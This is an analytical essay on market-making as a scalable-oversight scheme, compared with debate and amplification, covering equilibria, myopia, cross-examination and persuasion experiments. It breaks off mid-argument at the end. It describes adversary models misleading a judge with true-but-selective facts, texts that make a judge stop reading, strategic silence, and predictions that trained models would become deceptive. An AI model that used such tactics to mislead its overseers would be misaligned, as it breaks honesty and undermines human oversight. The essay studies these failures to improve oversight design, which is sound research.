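A comment on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* points out that amplification requires a person to find good sub-questions, while debate only requires that they exist, because the debaters can find them and the judge only checks each step. Market-making is closer to debate, since the adversary chooses what to quote. But the adversary earns its reward by moving the forecast, and a circular argument may move it as effectively as a sound one.

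### Conflicts too spread out to show

The predictors in the table above are wrong but consistent. A predictor can also give answers that contradict one another without any short argument revealing the contradiction. Hubinger acknowledged this in *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), a post made up mostly of notes by Irving.

Market-making should handle a conflict between two answers well. In an example Irving borrowed from the economist Tyler Cowen, economic stimulus makes sense only if supply is elastic (responds strongly to price), and a higher minimum wage makes sense only if supply is inelastic. A model might recommend stimulus in one debate and a higher minimum wage in another without contradicting itself in either. In market-making, the adversary can quote one recommendation while arguing about the other. Hubinger therefore described market-making as a way to make the predictor consistent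 across all questions.

This works only if the conflict fits into an argument the judge can read. Hubinger wrote that market-making otherwise has no mechanism to correct it. He concluded that the scheme implicitly assumes every tree of arguments has a short summary that the adversary can give to the judge.

Irving's notes describe a case where this might fail. A language model can turn a sentence about huskies into one about tomatoes through a series of small changes. *Notes on Learning the Prior* cites an experiment in which a model did roughly this, and almost all the sentences in between were grammatical. Irving imagined an extremely long series that returns to its starting point, forming a ring. Any one argument covers only part of the ring, but the answer to some question depends on how the probabilities around the whole ring fit together. A dishonest model could give a high probability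 to whichever part is under discussion, a strategy Irving called "lie via normalization".

As a simplified example, suppose a satellite will fall somewhere on the equator, which we divide into 40,000 one-kilometre stretches. The probabilities for all the stretches must add up to 1. If the predictor gives each stretch a probability of 1 in 1,000, they add up to 40. But a judge who reads the answers for only 100 neighbouring stretches sees a total of 0.1, which is possible.

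The adversary can solve this simple version by quoting the predictor's totals for the two halves of the equator, then for the quarters, and so on. The total for the whole equator has to be 1, so on at least one of these questions the quoted parts won't add up to the predictor's answer. Each total summarises a long stretch in one number. Irving's case is harder because the statements on his ring overlap in meaning and depend on one another, so one number may not summarise half the ring.

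Shah suggested that splitting might work even then. Suppose two debaters disagree about the probability that every sentence in a long text is true. One says 10⁻³⁰, from multiplying 10⁻¹³ for the first half by 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half if the first is true. The other agrees about the first half but gives the second 10⁻¹¹, which makes the total 10⁻²⁴. They keep splitting the part they disagree about until it is a single sentence. The judge then needs the probability of that sentence given all the others, but can't work it out directly. Shah thought an ordinary debate could settle this by quoting from the rest of the text. Irving didn't know what such a debate would look like, and took this as some evidence that it may not exist.

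Irving hoped that the probability of a whole set of statements could be computed from the probabilities of small groups of them. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that this is not literally true. Any two of the events "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4" happen together with probability 1/4, and so do all three, because a roll of 1 satisfies them all. If "2 or 3" replaces "1 or 4", any two events still happen together with probability 1/4, but all three can't happen at once. A judge who looks only at pairs can't tell these cases apart. Hubinger considered market-making's need for short summaries very similar to Irving's assumption.

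Shah worried that a capable enough model would eventually find misleading arguments that exploit exceptions to the assumption. Irving replied that an approximate version of the assumption could still hold, with a margin of error that doesn't have to grow without limit as models become more intelligent. His example was numerically stable computer arithmetic, where rounding causes small errors but even an arbitrarily intelligent adversary can't find inputs that break the stability guarantee. Applying this idea would require knowing how the assumption fails and how large a margin it needs.

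Irving also suggested sampling probabilities from all around the ring. In the satellite example, 100 randomly chosen stretches would have an average probability of 1 in 1,000, which implies a total of about 40. But the sample has to be random, and a market-making judge can't trust the adversary's claim that it is.

Hubinger suggested using pointers, so that the predictor could help with the parts of a long argument that the judge can't read. He said the practical implications were very unclear. The judge couldn't fully check the predictor's explanations either, so they would also have to rest on simpler questions.

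## Does training settle on the equilibrium that the proofs assume?

Hubinger's proofs describe what an unexploitable predictor would answer, so they assume that one exists and that training produces it. With some judges, no predictor is unexploitable, because the adversary has an argument against every forecast. When arguments can run in a circle, several wrong predictors may be unexploitable. Even where a stable forecast exists, training still has to find it.

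Rohin Shah doubted both assumptions in the comments on *AI safety via market making*. He suspected that whenever the predictor forecasts the final answer well, the adversary would have an incentive to switch to arguments that make the forecast wrong.

### Judges that leave no forecast stable

In an example with invented numbers, the adversary has one round and two possible arguments. The judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 after argument A and 0.2 after argument B. The adversary's reward is the distance between the forecast and the judge's probability, so it sends whichever argument leaves that probability further from the forecast.

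If the predictor expects A, its best forecast is 0.9. But then A earns the adversary nothing and B earns 0.7, so the adversary switches to B. The predictor's best forecast is now 0.2, and the adversary switches back to A. No forecast is stable as long as the adversary always makes a definite choice.

The adversary can also choose between A and B at random, but unless both arguments earn the same reward, it does better by sending one of them more often. The rewards are equal when the forecast is 0.55, halfway between 0.2 and 0.9. The predictor's best forecast is the average of the judge's answers, which is 0.55 only if the adversary sends A and B equally often. An even mixture and a forecast of 0.55 therefore form an equilibrium, meaning that neither model can do better by changing on its own.

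The forecast is 0.55 whether the right answer is yes or no. The judge always finishes at 0.9 or 0.2, so the forecast never matches the judge's final view. Adding a third argument that leaves the judge at 0.6 doesn't change the forecast, because the adversary would never gain by sending it. With one round, the stable forecast is always halfway between the two most extreme views that an argument can produce.

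Shah noted that, in general, no equilibrium with definite choices exists if, for every answer, the adversary can say something that makes the judge give a different one, even when the original answer was true. He thought the adversary probably could do this, and that the predictor might then give the true answer only some of the time.

The result changes if both arguments fit in the transcript. Suppose a judge who has read A and B settles at 0.7, whatever the order, and the adversary must send a new argument in each of two rounds. The judge will always finish at 0.7, so a forecast of 0.7 is stable from the start. That forecast is no longer stable if the adversary may stay silent. After A, with the forecast at 0.7, the adversary earns 0.2 by staying silent, because the judge has read only A and stays at 0.9. It would earn nothing by sending B.

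### Counting coins

Hubinger argued that the adversary would stop using a misleading argument if a further argument could undo its effect. Shah replied that this works only if all the arguments fit in the transcript, and gave an example about counting coins.

Suppose the question is how many of a large number of tossed coins came up heads. Both models can see every coin, but each argument shows the judge only one. The judge counts every unseen coin as half a head, which is correct on average if the adversary chooses at random which coins to show.

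Suppose there are 1,000 coins, 600 of them heads, and the transcript has room for ten. If the adversary shows random coins, the judge sees six heads on average and adds 495 for the other 990 coins. The predictor's best first forecast is therefore 501, even though it can see all 600 heads. Each head the adversary shows raises the forecast by about 0.4, and each tail lowers it by about 0.6. The adversary keeps getting a reward of about 0.5 per round, whereas it would get none if the predictor gave the true answer from the start and never changed it.

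Showing random coins isn't quite stable here, because tails earn more than heads. The adversary should therefore show more tails, until the predictor learns to expect them and heads start to earn more. At equilibrium, the adversary shows heads and tails equally often, and the first forecast is 500. The forecast would be 500 whether there were 100 heads or 900, so it gives no information about the right answer.

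Shah accepted that the judge could solve this problem with the right strategy. For example, the judge could accept only counts built from the predictor's answers for the two halves of the list, as in the summing proof. But Shah didn't think it reasonable to assume that a judge would find such a strategy for every question people might want to ask.

He was less sure what would happen if the transcript had room for every coin. He guessed that the adversary would sometimes provide no information, because full disclosure would let the predictor settle on the true answer and leave the adversary with no reward.

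In the simplest case, a single coin has come up heads and the question is whether it did. The judge gives a probability of 1 after seeing the coin and 0.5 otherwise. With one round, the adversary earns 0.5 by staying silent if the forecast is 1, or by showing the coin if the forecast is 0.5. The other choice earns nothing in each case. At equilibrium, the forecast is 0.75 and the adversary stays silent half the time.

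Extra rounds reduce this error. With two rounds, silence in round one leads to a forecast of 0.75 and showing the coin leads to a forecast of 1, so the stable first forecast is the midpoint, 0.875. Each further round halves the remaining error, and with ten rounds the first forecast is above 0.999. The adversary may still stay silent in any round, but it will almost certainly show the coin before the end.

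This calculation assumes a fixed number of rounds. Hubinger meant the rounds to stop when the forecast settles, which could happen while the coin is still hidden. Under Gho and colleagues' stopping rule, for instance, the judge might have received only two messages. If the adversary was silent both times, the judge would answer 0.5, and training would penalise the predictor for a forecast close to the truth.

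The judge could avoid the problem by using the rule that repairs the EXP proof. Under that rule, the judge falls back on the predictor's forecast when the adversary offers no valid argument, so a forecast of 1 would be stable. This works only where the judge can tell which arguments are valid.

### What a myopic adversary takes as fixed

Hubinger replied that an adversary that withholds coins to keep the predictor uncertain is highly non-myopic. Shah disagreed, because such an adversary doesn't have to sacrifice reward in one round to gain more in another. If the predictor has adapted to an adversary that is sometimes silent, the adversary can expect some reward in every round, whereas it would expect none under full disclosure.

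Hubinger and Shah meant different things by myopia. Hubinger's adversary treats the predictor as fixed and picks the argument that earns the most in the current round. Shah's adversary also considers how its general behaviour has shaped the predictor. The predictor is uncertain because it has learned that the adversary is often silent, and the adversary benefits from that uncertainty.

An argument sent now can't change what the predictor learned earlier, so Hubinger called this kind of influence acausal. He compared his version of myopia to causal decision theory, which ranks actions by their effects. Shah's version was closer to evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by the outcomes you would expect on learning that they were taken, or to updateless decision theory, which selects the policy that would have been best to choose in advance.

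Hubinger insisted on the causal version, arguing that a myopic model can still be deceptive if it takes acausal effects into account, while a fully causal one can't. He also wanted the predictor to make each forecast as if the forecast could not affect the outcome.

With the single coin, however, even a causal adversary has a reason to stay silent, because silence earns it 0.5 in that round if it takes a forecast of 1 as fixed. The two models reach the same equilibrium at 0.75 by responding to each other, even if the adversary isn't trying to keep the predictor uncertain. Hubinger's restriction rules out silence as a deliberate strategy, but it doesn't make the true answer stable.

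This calculation compares the last forecast with the judge's answer. Hubinger also allows another run of the predictor to replace that answer. In that case, if the predictor always output 1, neither silence nor the coin would earn anything. But a predictor that forecasts the judge correctly after every transcript would output 0.5 after a silent one, and silence would again earn 0.5.

Shah then asked how to train a system with the myopia Hubinger wanted. Hubinger suggested starting with a method that rewards each step separately, such as a policy gradient, which makes outputs more likely when they earn more reward. This gives the model no incentive to look beyond the current step, but it doesn't guarantee that it won't. For a guarantee, he relied on his proposed penalty for signs of planning, cross-examination, and tools for inspecting the model's internal workings. He said it was "still pretty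 unknown" whether this would work.

Shah answered that the myopic training method was the part he expected to fail. He asked whether the predictor in the coin example would end up reporting the truth if data, model capacity and exploration were unlimited. He guessed that it wouldn't, and said he might write some simple code to find out.

The one-coin, one-round case supports his guess. A policy gradient would make silence more likely when the forecast is above 0.75 and less likely when it is below 0.75. This pushes the system away from a forecast of 1, even with unlimited data.

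Neither Gho and colleagues nor Holmes trained any models, so their work can't answer Shah's question. Gho and colleagues list convergence as one advantage of market-making over debate, arguing that a market equilibrium provides a mathematical rule for when to stop. But their rule applies to the forecasts on a single question. Those forecasts could settle on every question while training kept changing both models.

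### Why debate is easier to analyse

An equilibrium can exist without training reaching it. In the example with arguments A and B, whether training reaches it depends on how the predictor learns. Suppose training repeats the same question, the predictor's first forecast is 0.5, and the adversary always sends the argument that earns it more reward. One predictor copies the judge's latest answer, while another averages its first forecast with all the judge's answers so far.

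| Time the question comes up | Forecast that copies the latest answer | Forecast that averages | Argument sent in both cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | A |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.70 | B |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.53 | A |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.63 | B |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.54 | A |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.60 | B |

The copying predictor alternates between 0.9 and 0.2 forever, while the averaging predictor approaches 0.55. Training a neural network in small steps is more like averaging, so it might well settle in a case this simple, but the forecast it settled on would not depend on the truth.

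General theory applies to debate because debate is a zero-sum game, in which whatever one debater gains, the other loses. In a finite zero-sum game where players may choose at random, Alice can secure a certain average score whatever Bob does, and Bob can stop her from getting more. Every equilibrium gives this average score, so it doesn't matter which one training finds.

Some simple learning methods also provably work in such games. Suppose two players compete repeatedly, and each learns well enough that no single fixed strategy would have earned them noticeably more over the whole run. Their average play then approaches an equilibrium, though their latest play may not. For example, two people playing rock-paper-scissors may keep switching to whatever beats the other's last choice, but the average of all their choices can still approach the equilibrium mixture.

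Market-making is not zero-sum, so the guarantees for zero-sum games don't apply to it. Suppose the forecast is 0.5 and the judge also ends at 0.5. The predictor's loss is 0.69, even though its forecast was perfect, and the adversary's reward is 0. If the forecast is 0.8 and the judge ends at 0.9, the predictor's loss is 0.36 and the adversary's reward is 0.1. Both models do better in the second case.

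Shah also objected that market-making isn't really a game. The adversary's arguments affect which transcript it will see next, but it is trained to ignore this, so it is neither solving an ordinary planning problem over several rounds nor trying to maximise its total score. He thought one could prove that debate converges when models train against copies of themselves, because it is zero-sum. He also expected that one could prove amplification would reach the truth in the coin example, where the sub-questions need not be circular.

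These guarantees apply to an idealised learner that can eventually try every strategy. A language model can't try every possible argument, and it won't learn to use a winning argument it never tries. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025) lists exploration guarantees among the things debate still needs, along with good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments (arguments too complicated for the debaters to find the flaw). Debate's training target is better understood, but real training could still fail to reach it.

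### Errors along a chain of quotations

Even if the right answers are stable, the predictor will make some mistakes while learning them. With quotation, those mistakes also spoil the training signal on other questions.

Suppose an answer depends on a chain of 1,000 quotations, and the predictor gets each one right with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that all 1,000 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 in 100,000. With a chain of 69 quotations, the chance is already below one half.

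| Chance that each link is right | All 10 links right | All 1,000 links right | All 1,000,000 links right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.999 | 99% | 37% | Practically zero |
| 0.99999 | 99.99% | 99% | 0.005% |

For the whole chain to be reliable, the error rate per link has to be inversely proportional to the chain's length. The EXP proof can involve chains of about 2¹⁰⁰ links. The predictor would have an even chance of getting such a chain entirely right only if it made a mistake on no more than about one link in 10³⁰.

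A mistake in the chain doesn't always make the final answer wrong, since two mistakes can cancel out and some links may not affect the result. But if mistakes usually carry through, the judge's feedback on later links will be wrong more often than right. Training would then reward the predictor for agreeing with its earlier mistakes and penalise it for the correct answer, so one commenter thought a useful result would have to guarantee a reasonable training signal for some class of problems.

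Training can repair the chain starting from the checkable end, as with the short lists in the summing example. But every link must stay right while training works on the later ones. Because the same network supplies all the answers, an update that improves link 500 might bring back a mistake at link 3, which would spoil the feedback on every link after it. Developers could guard against this by continuing to train on the early links, although this would use part of the training budget.

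### Questions that take longer to settle than any in training

Even if training works perfectly on every question it includes, another gap remains, because the judge has limited time for each one and users may ask questions that people need far longer to settle. The commenter who asked Hubinger about liberal democracy in 1690 had this problem in mind.

If training stops after a fixed number of rounds, then on questions that converge slowly, the predictor may learn to forecast a view that depends mostly on the judge's background and psychology. Stopping early would do less harm if the judge stayed reasonably uncertain until the arguments had run out, but the commenter thought most people would find this hard. The commenter suggested stopping at convergence instead and discarding questions that took too long, in the hope that the predictor could extrapolate to slower questions.

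The training loss can't show whether a model has settled on the equilibrium that the proofs assume. Suppose the judge's view settles within 50 rounds on every training question. A predictor of the judge's eventual view will then have the same loss as a predictor of the judge's view after 100 rounds, because the two views are identical on those questions. The predictors will differ only on questions that take more than 100 rounds to settle. Hubinger said he would call the 100-round predictor an inner alignment failure, meaning that the model's aim differs from its training objective, though he agreed that the distinction was murky.

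He suggested asking what the simplest model that fits the training data would do on other questions. He thought this kind of analysis generally suggests that most training setups of this kind would produce a deceptive model, or at least an unintended one. An overseer who inspects the model during training might still steer it away from that outcome.

The commenter pressed him on slow questions that are also urgent, such as whether to support a proposed system of government run by AI, or how to respond to a hostile superintelligence trying to extort most of people's resources. The commenter asked what answers people would get to these from a predictor trained on much quicker questions.

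Hubinger guessed that if developers simply scaled up the methods of the time, the model would try to deceive them. If it wasn't deceptive, he guessed that it would pursue some odd substitute for the judge's settled view. If it did forecast the judge's view after some number of steps, he thought the simplest way to do so would have no fixed cutoff. It might average the judge's views over different numbers of steps, with less weight on larger numbers.

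Even this last possibility wouldn't help with a question that takes the judge very many rounds to settle. If each round gets 10% less weight than the one before, the first 20 rounds receive about 88% of the total weight, and everything after round 100 receives less than 0.003%. The forecast would hardly reflect a permanent change of mind at round 1,000.

Hubinger thought market-making was a good target for training, but he said he wasn't offering it as a solution to generalisation problems like this one. For the urgent cases, he hoped people could avoid decisions that lock in the future while they were still working things out, though he accepted that this might not be possible. He also hoped more capable systems would help, if someone found a way to make them honestly report everything they knew.

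## Can the adversary manipulate the judge when no side is assigned to the truth?

Even if training converges and the predictor forecasts the judge's final view exactly, the forecast will be wrong if the adversary persuades the judge of something false. In a debate, an opponent can object, but market-making has only one adversary, which is rewarded for moving the forecast in either direction.

In an invented example, the question is whether a house fire started in the kitchen. It did, and a judge who knew all the evidence would give "yes" a probability of 0.9. The adversary can point out that the bedroom smoke alarm went off first. This is true but misleading, because the kitchen alarm had no battery. A judge who hears only about the bedroom alarm gives "yes" a probability of 0.3.

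If Alice and Bob debate the question, Alice says the kitchen and Bob says the bedroom. When Bob brings up the bedroom alarm, Alice will mention the missing battery, because she wins only if the judge ends up agreeing with her. Debate's theorem makes this precise: with a suitable judge, the debater who defends the true answer has a winning strategy. Market-making has no one in Alice's position:

1. The adversary's reward for a round is the distance between the current forecast and the next one.
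2. If the forecast is already 0.9, a full and honest account leaves it there and earns nothing. Mentioning only the bedroom alarm can earn 0.6.
3. The predictor does best by matching the judge's final view. If the judge will end at 0.3, the best forecast is 0.3.
4. So neither model loses any reward because the judge ends up with a false belief.

This problem gets worse as the predictor improves. Early in training, the adversary can earn a lot of reward by correcting the predictor's mistakes. Once the predictor is right, the adversary can earn reward only by making misleading arguments.

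Debate's advantage is clearest on yes-or-no questions, where one of two opposing answers must be right. If the answers are free text, both debaters may defend false ones, because each picks the answer most likely to win. Irving and colleagues based their case for debate on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Market-making depends on the same claim, and the adversary must also have an incentive to supply the refutation.

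### When a later round pays for the correction

The adversary often does have a reason to correct the misleading point. After the forecast has dropped to 0.3, mentioning the missing battery raises the forecast back to 0.9 and earns the adversary 0.6. As Hubinger argued, a predictor that has learned to expect the correction will stay at 0.9, so the misleading point will eventually earn nothing.

How well this works depends on which corrections exist and who has the last word. Suppose the number of rounds is fixed and both models have fully adapted to each other. As in the coin example, the stable forecast is then halfway between the two most extreme forecasts that the next message can lead to. The table gives the first forecast for three judges, who all end at 0.9 if nothing has misled them and at 0.3 if something has:

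| Rounds | One explanation protects the judge for good | Every misleading point has a correction, but new ones never run out | Nothing can undo the misleading point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.600 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.825 | 0.600 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 0.899 | 0.600 | 0.301 |

With one round, the adversary can either mislead the judge or stay silent, so the forecast for each judge is 0.6, halfway between 0.3 and 0.9. With two rounds, the adversary can protect the first judge immediately, which leads to 0.9, or wait until the last round, which leads to 0.6, so the first judge's forecast is 0.75. For the third judge, the options lead to 0.3 and 0.6, so the forecast is 0.45. One message can always make the second judge right or wrong, so extra rounds don't change that judge's forecast.

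Hubinger's reply therefore works for the first judge but not for the other two. Extra rounds bring the forecast closer to whichever belief no later message can change, whether that belief is true or false. A debate can also end on a new lie, but its rules can at least give both sides a final statement, which market-making can't do because it has no sides.

### A judge who stops reading

In the comments on *AI safety via market making*, a reader called Ofer described an extreme version of the third judge. In the first round, the adversary sends a text that makes the judge give a probability as far as possible from the forecast and ignore everything that follows. The later forecasts all equal the judge's answer, so they look stable, and the adversary has earned the largest reward available for its first message.

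If such texts exist for both "yes" and "no", the adversary can move the judge's probability of "yes" to either 1 or 0, and the stable first forecast is 0.5 on every question. Developers would soon notice that the predictor was useless. If such a text exists only for "yes", the failure is harder to notice, because with enough rounds the predictor gives a confident and stable "yes" whatever the truth is.

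Another commenter imagined the judge obeying an instruction from the adversary to run out of the room. Someone objected that the adversary never writes directly to the judge, and that the predictor gives its output only after the two models have converged. The commenter answered that no real person has to leave, because the forecast will settle in the same way if the predictor expects that a judge who read the instruction would leave.

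A rule requiring the judge to read to the end couldn't make the judge keep an open mind. Ofer later added that the problem isn't specific to market-making and seems to apply to debate too. This seems right, since an honest opponent can't help a judge who has stopped paying attention.

The misleading argument doesn't have to be this dramatic. Hubinger conceded that false arguments might beat every true one, and that concession applies even to a judge who reads everything. He also noted that market-making inherits such "deceptive equilibria" from debate. Market-making lets the judge hear more than two positions, but that helps only if the judge can tell which is right.

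### The proofs use a judge that no one can manipulate

None of these cases can arise in Hubinger's proofs. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, the judge "only listens to" arguments of a few listed forms, all of which the judge can check. An instruction to leave the room has none of these forms, so it has no effect. The proofs specify the judge's strategy, and so assume rather than show that the adversary can't manipulate the judge.

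The proof for debate makes a similar assumption, since its judge substitutes values into a formula and eloquence can't change the result. Irving pointed out in 2022 that this leaves out a losing debater's incentive to gamble on a lie that might work. If the judge is a deterministic algorithm, the same text always has the same effect, so there is nothing to gamble on. He suggested that debates with more than two players might reduce this incentive, and that studying the question would require a different mathematical model of the judge.

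In market-making, whether the adversary is rewarded for making the judge's answer unpredictable depends on how training scores the last round. Suppose the forecast is 0.5, and the adversary writes a confusing text that makes the judge answer 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the predictor runs once more after the text, it will still output 0.5, and the adversary will get no reward. But if training uses the judge's answer as the last forecast, which Hubinger also allows, the adversary gets a reward of 0.5 every time.

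It's also unclear what list of permitted arguments a judge could use outside mathematics. In the fire example, the misleading point and its correction are both true statements about smoke alarms. A rule about the form of an argument would have to accept both or reject both. To treat them differently, the judge would already need to know that the kitchen alarm mattered.

### Cross-examination as a remedy

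Hubinger's main remedy was cross-examination, borrowed from a version of debate. Each argument comes with a copy of the adversary saved when it wrote that argument. In the next round, the adversary can question that copy or use tools to inspect its internal workings.

Suppose the adversary invents a neighbour who saw flames in the bedroom first, and the forecast drops from 0.9 to 0.3. In the next round, the adversary asks the stored copy where the neighbour was standing and which window the flames came from. If the answers contradict each other, the adversary can show this to the judge, who will disregard the story. The forecast then returns to about 0.9, and the adversary earns 0.6 for exposing the lie. Once the predictor has learned that lies like this are always exposed, its forecast will stop changing in response to them, and the adversary will earn nothing by telling them. Hubinger hoped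 this would work against every way of lying.

Cross-examination works best on statements that the adversary knows are false. The point about the bedroom alarm is true, so an honest copy would confirm it. The copy might also reveal the missing battery, but only if the adversary asks about it, and then the adversary could have told the judge directly. Cross-examination also doesn't expose a false claim that the adversary believes. If the forecast was wrong before the lie, exposing the lie only brings back the earlier mistake.

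It is also unclear why the stored copy would answer honestly. Under per-step myopia, its reward depended only on the next forecast, which came before the questioning, so it gains nothing from either keeping up the lie or confessing. Its answers would depend on how its training generalises, and they would matter unless the inspection tools were good enough to replace them. The questioning also never covers a lie told in the last round.

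Hubinger acknowledged that cross-examination leaves a larger gap because it does nothing to stop the predictor, the model people will use, from becoming deceptive. He relied on his proposed penalty for signs of planning to address this.

### Rewarding improvement instead of movement

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's generalisation of market-making has a different remedy, which is to change the adversary's reward. In their example above, a persuasive claim raises the judge's probability for an event from 0.1 to 0.4, and its context then lowers it to 0.2. The judge wants forecasts with a high logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened.

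Suppose one message gives the claim and the next gives the context. Three reward rules produce these results, with natural logarithms and free messages:

| Reward rule | Claim | Context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance the forecast moves | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Expected improvement in the score, judged when the message arrives | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Expected improvement in the score, judged at the end | −0.05 | 0.09 |

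The last row is their marginal-value reward, which values each message, minus its price, only after the judge has seen them all. At the end of this example, the judge gives the event a probability of 0.2. The judge therefore values the move from 0.1 to 0.4 at

0.2 × log(0.4/0.1) + 0.8 × log(0.6/0.9) ≈ −0.05.

(The paper compares only the scores for the case where the event happens. Averaging over both outcomes, as in the table, supports the same conclusion.)

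The two marginal-value rewards add up to about 0.04, the gain from moving straight from 0.1 to 0.2. A model that sends the claim and its context in one message earns that 0.04. If it sends only the claim, another model can earn 0.09 by adding the context, and the first model loses 0.05. The rule thus gives a sender some of an honest debater's stake in the outcome, without assigning anyone an answer to defend.

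The senders in this scheme are copies of one model, and each can send a message or stay silent. The game isn't zero-sum, so a fixed group of copies could cooperate to maximize its total reward. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh set no limit on the number of copies, and the possibility that one more will expose the group is supposed to prevent this cooperation.

The judge here is still ideal and updates perfectly on every message. The senders choose what to reveal but can't directly state a false value for any fact. These assumptions rule out a judge who stops reading, much as the list of permitted arguments does in Hubinger's proofs.

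### An opening message that survives every reply

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also describe what the copies will do at equilibrium. They use a strict version of equilibrium in which every copy makes its best choice at every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. Their theorem has three parts:

1. The first copy sends a message that is *inextensible*.
2. Every later copy sends nothing.
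3. If several messages are inextensible, the first copy sends the one that looks most valuable to a judge who has seen only that message.

A message is inextensible if every profitable reply to it has a profitable counter-reply that leaves an inextensible exchange. The simplest case is a message with no profitable reply. Written out in full, the condition is that for every profitable reply there is a profitable counter-reply such that for every further profitable reply there is another profitable counter-reply, and so on. The formulas that debate settles have the same alternation of "for every" and "there is". In market-making, the alternation comes from copies of one model that might each profit from replying to the last, rather than from two opponents taking turns as in debate.

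The proof works backwards from the end of the game. A copy can always earn zero by sending nothing, so it sends a message only if its expected payoff is at least zero. If the opening message is inextensible, a later copy would answer any reply from the second copy, so the second copy sends nothing. The later copies then send nothing for the same reason.

This proof has two gaps. The smaller one is in the definition of a profitable reply, which includes any reply that earns zero or more. Sending nothing earns zero, so every message would have a profitable reply and no exchange could be final. Requiring a reward above zero fixes this.

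The other gap is that the proof treats a reply as not worth sending if it has a profitable answer. But the answer might add to the reply instead of refuting it. Suppose a reply improves the judge's decision by 5, an answer to it adds a detail that improves the decision by another 1, and no message after that is worth sending. By the definition, the opening message is inextensible, because the only reply has a profitable answer. Yet the second copy would send the reply and earn 5, so the theorem's claim that it stays silent is false.

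Letting a copy combine several messages into one would repair the proof. The second copy could then send the reply and the extra detail together, earn 6, and leave nothing worth adding, so the opening message would correctly no longer count as inextensible. This works in general because the judge calculates all the rewards from the same final information, so the rewards for a series of messages add up to the reward for one message that combines them. The paper already assumes that prices add up too. With both changes, the theorem appears to hold if the information to reveal is finite and there are no ties.

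### When defending the truth costs too much

Even with a correct proof, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the opening message is the most useful one. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give a counterexample in which the judge chooses between two options, A and B. With full information, B is worth 1 and A is worth 0.

| Messages the judge has seen | Estimated value of A | Estimated value of B | Judge's choice |
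| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 0 | A |
| The first | 0 | 1 | B |
| The first and second | 1 | 0 | A |
| All three | 0 | 1 | B |

The first two messages cost little to send, but the third costs 100. The first message is the best one to reveal because it leads the judge to the right choice at almost no cost. But if one copy sends it, another can earn nearly 1 by sending the second message, which refutes it. Only the third message can answer that refutation, and nobody sends it because it would improve the decision by only 1. The copy that sent the first message therefore loses 1 plus the cost of sending it. It does better by staying silent, so the judge stays with A.

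Any price above 1 gives the same outcome as a price of 100, because restoring the right choice is worth only 1. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove a limit on how far the equilibrium can fall short of the best message, based on the cost of defending that message, but they haven't done so yet.

Hubinger's version doesn't penalize messages, but the transcript's length is limited. If the only proof that the kitchen alarm had no battery were 500 pages of maintenance records, the correction might not fit. Debate has the same weakness, because although Alice wants to defend the true answer at any length, her defence has to fit into what the judge will read.

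### Do true arguments persuade people more?

How much these failures matter in practice depends partly on how much more persuasive true arguments are than false ones. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) proposes measuring this by comparing the reward a model gets for defending the true answer with the reward it gets for defending the false one. It warns against using only the judge's accuracy. Current models are fairly truthful, so a judge who believed everything they said would score well without overseeing them.

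For example, suppose the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 after hearing a case for it, and the false answer 0.6 after hearing a case for that. If the model's reward is the judge's probability for its side, truth has an advantage of 0.2. In a scheme that gives each model an answer to defend, this advantage is always there. In market-making, it depends on the current forecast:

| Forecast for the true answer | Reward for the true case | Reward for the false case |
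| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

If there is only one round and the adversary must speak, the stable forecast for the true answer is 0.6, which is 0.5 plus half the advantage. If true and false cases were equally persuasive, the forecast would be 0.5 and the user would learn nothing from it.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found an advantage for true claims when the persuader and the participant had a conversation. When participants received only a bare hint, they were as likely to move from a true claim to a false one as the other way round. The paper suggests that conversation may expose contradictions and implausible arguments. Market-making falls between these two conditions, because the adversary gives reasons but the judge can't question the adversary. If the paper's explanation is right,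 it supports adding something like cross-examination to market-making.

The advantage was also smaller when the persuader was a language model than when it was a person. Human persuaders did worst when arguing for claims they knew were false, and the paper suggests people may find this hard to do convincingly. It also warns that the advantage may shrink further as AI systems become more persuasive.

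Language models may have a similar handicap. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that they persuade better when they agree with the position they defend. This would make a market-making adversary less effective at misleading people, because once the forecast matches its belief, the adversary can earn reward only by arguing against that belief. But training on that reward would teach it to overcome the handicap.

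Judges can still be wrong when one debater argues for the truth. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), two copies of GPT-4o debated factual claims about COVID-19, with one arguing for the truth each time, and human judges gave the wrong answer about 30% of the time. GPT-4o and a much smaller model did about equally well as judges, while models that played human-like characters did better.

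In the experiment closest to market-making, by Gho and colleagues, copies of one model played both parts. Accuracy rose on average, but the final answers were less accurate than the first ones in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and benchmark, by at most 3.5 percentage points. The largest gain was 20 points. Gho and colleagues assumed that both copies took part in good faith, and they wrote that the scheme's robustness to deceptive behaviour "remains unexplored". They trained neither copy, so the one sending arguments could not learn which misleading arguments worked. A trained adversary would practise this on every question, so it could do considerably more damage.

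## What do the results say about models with limited computing power?

Even with a judge nobody can manipulate, Hubinger's EXP proof needs a predictor that is right about every entry of an exponentially long computation, and nobody can build one. A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* turned this into a general argument:

1. No physical machine we can build solves problems outside P.
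2. At equilibrium, debate, amplification, market-making and recursive reward modelling would solve problems outside P.
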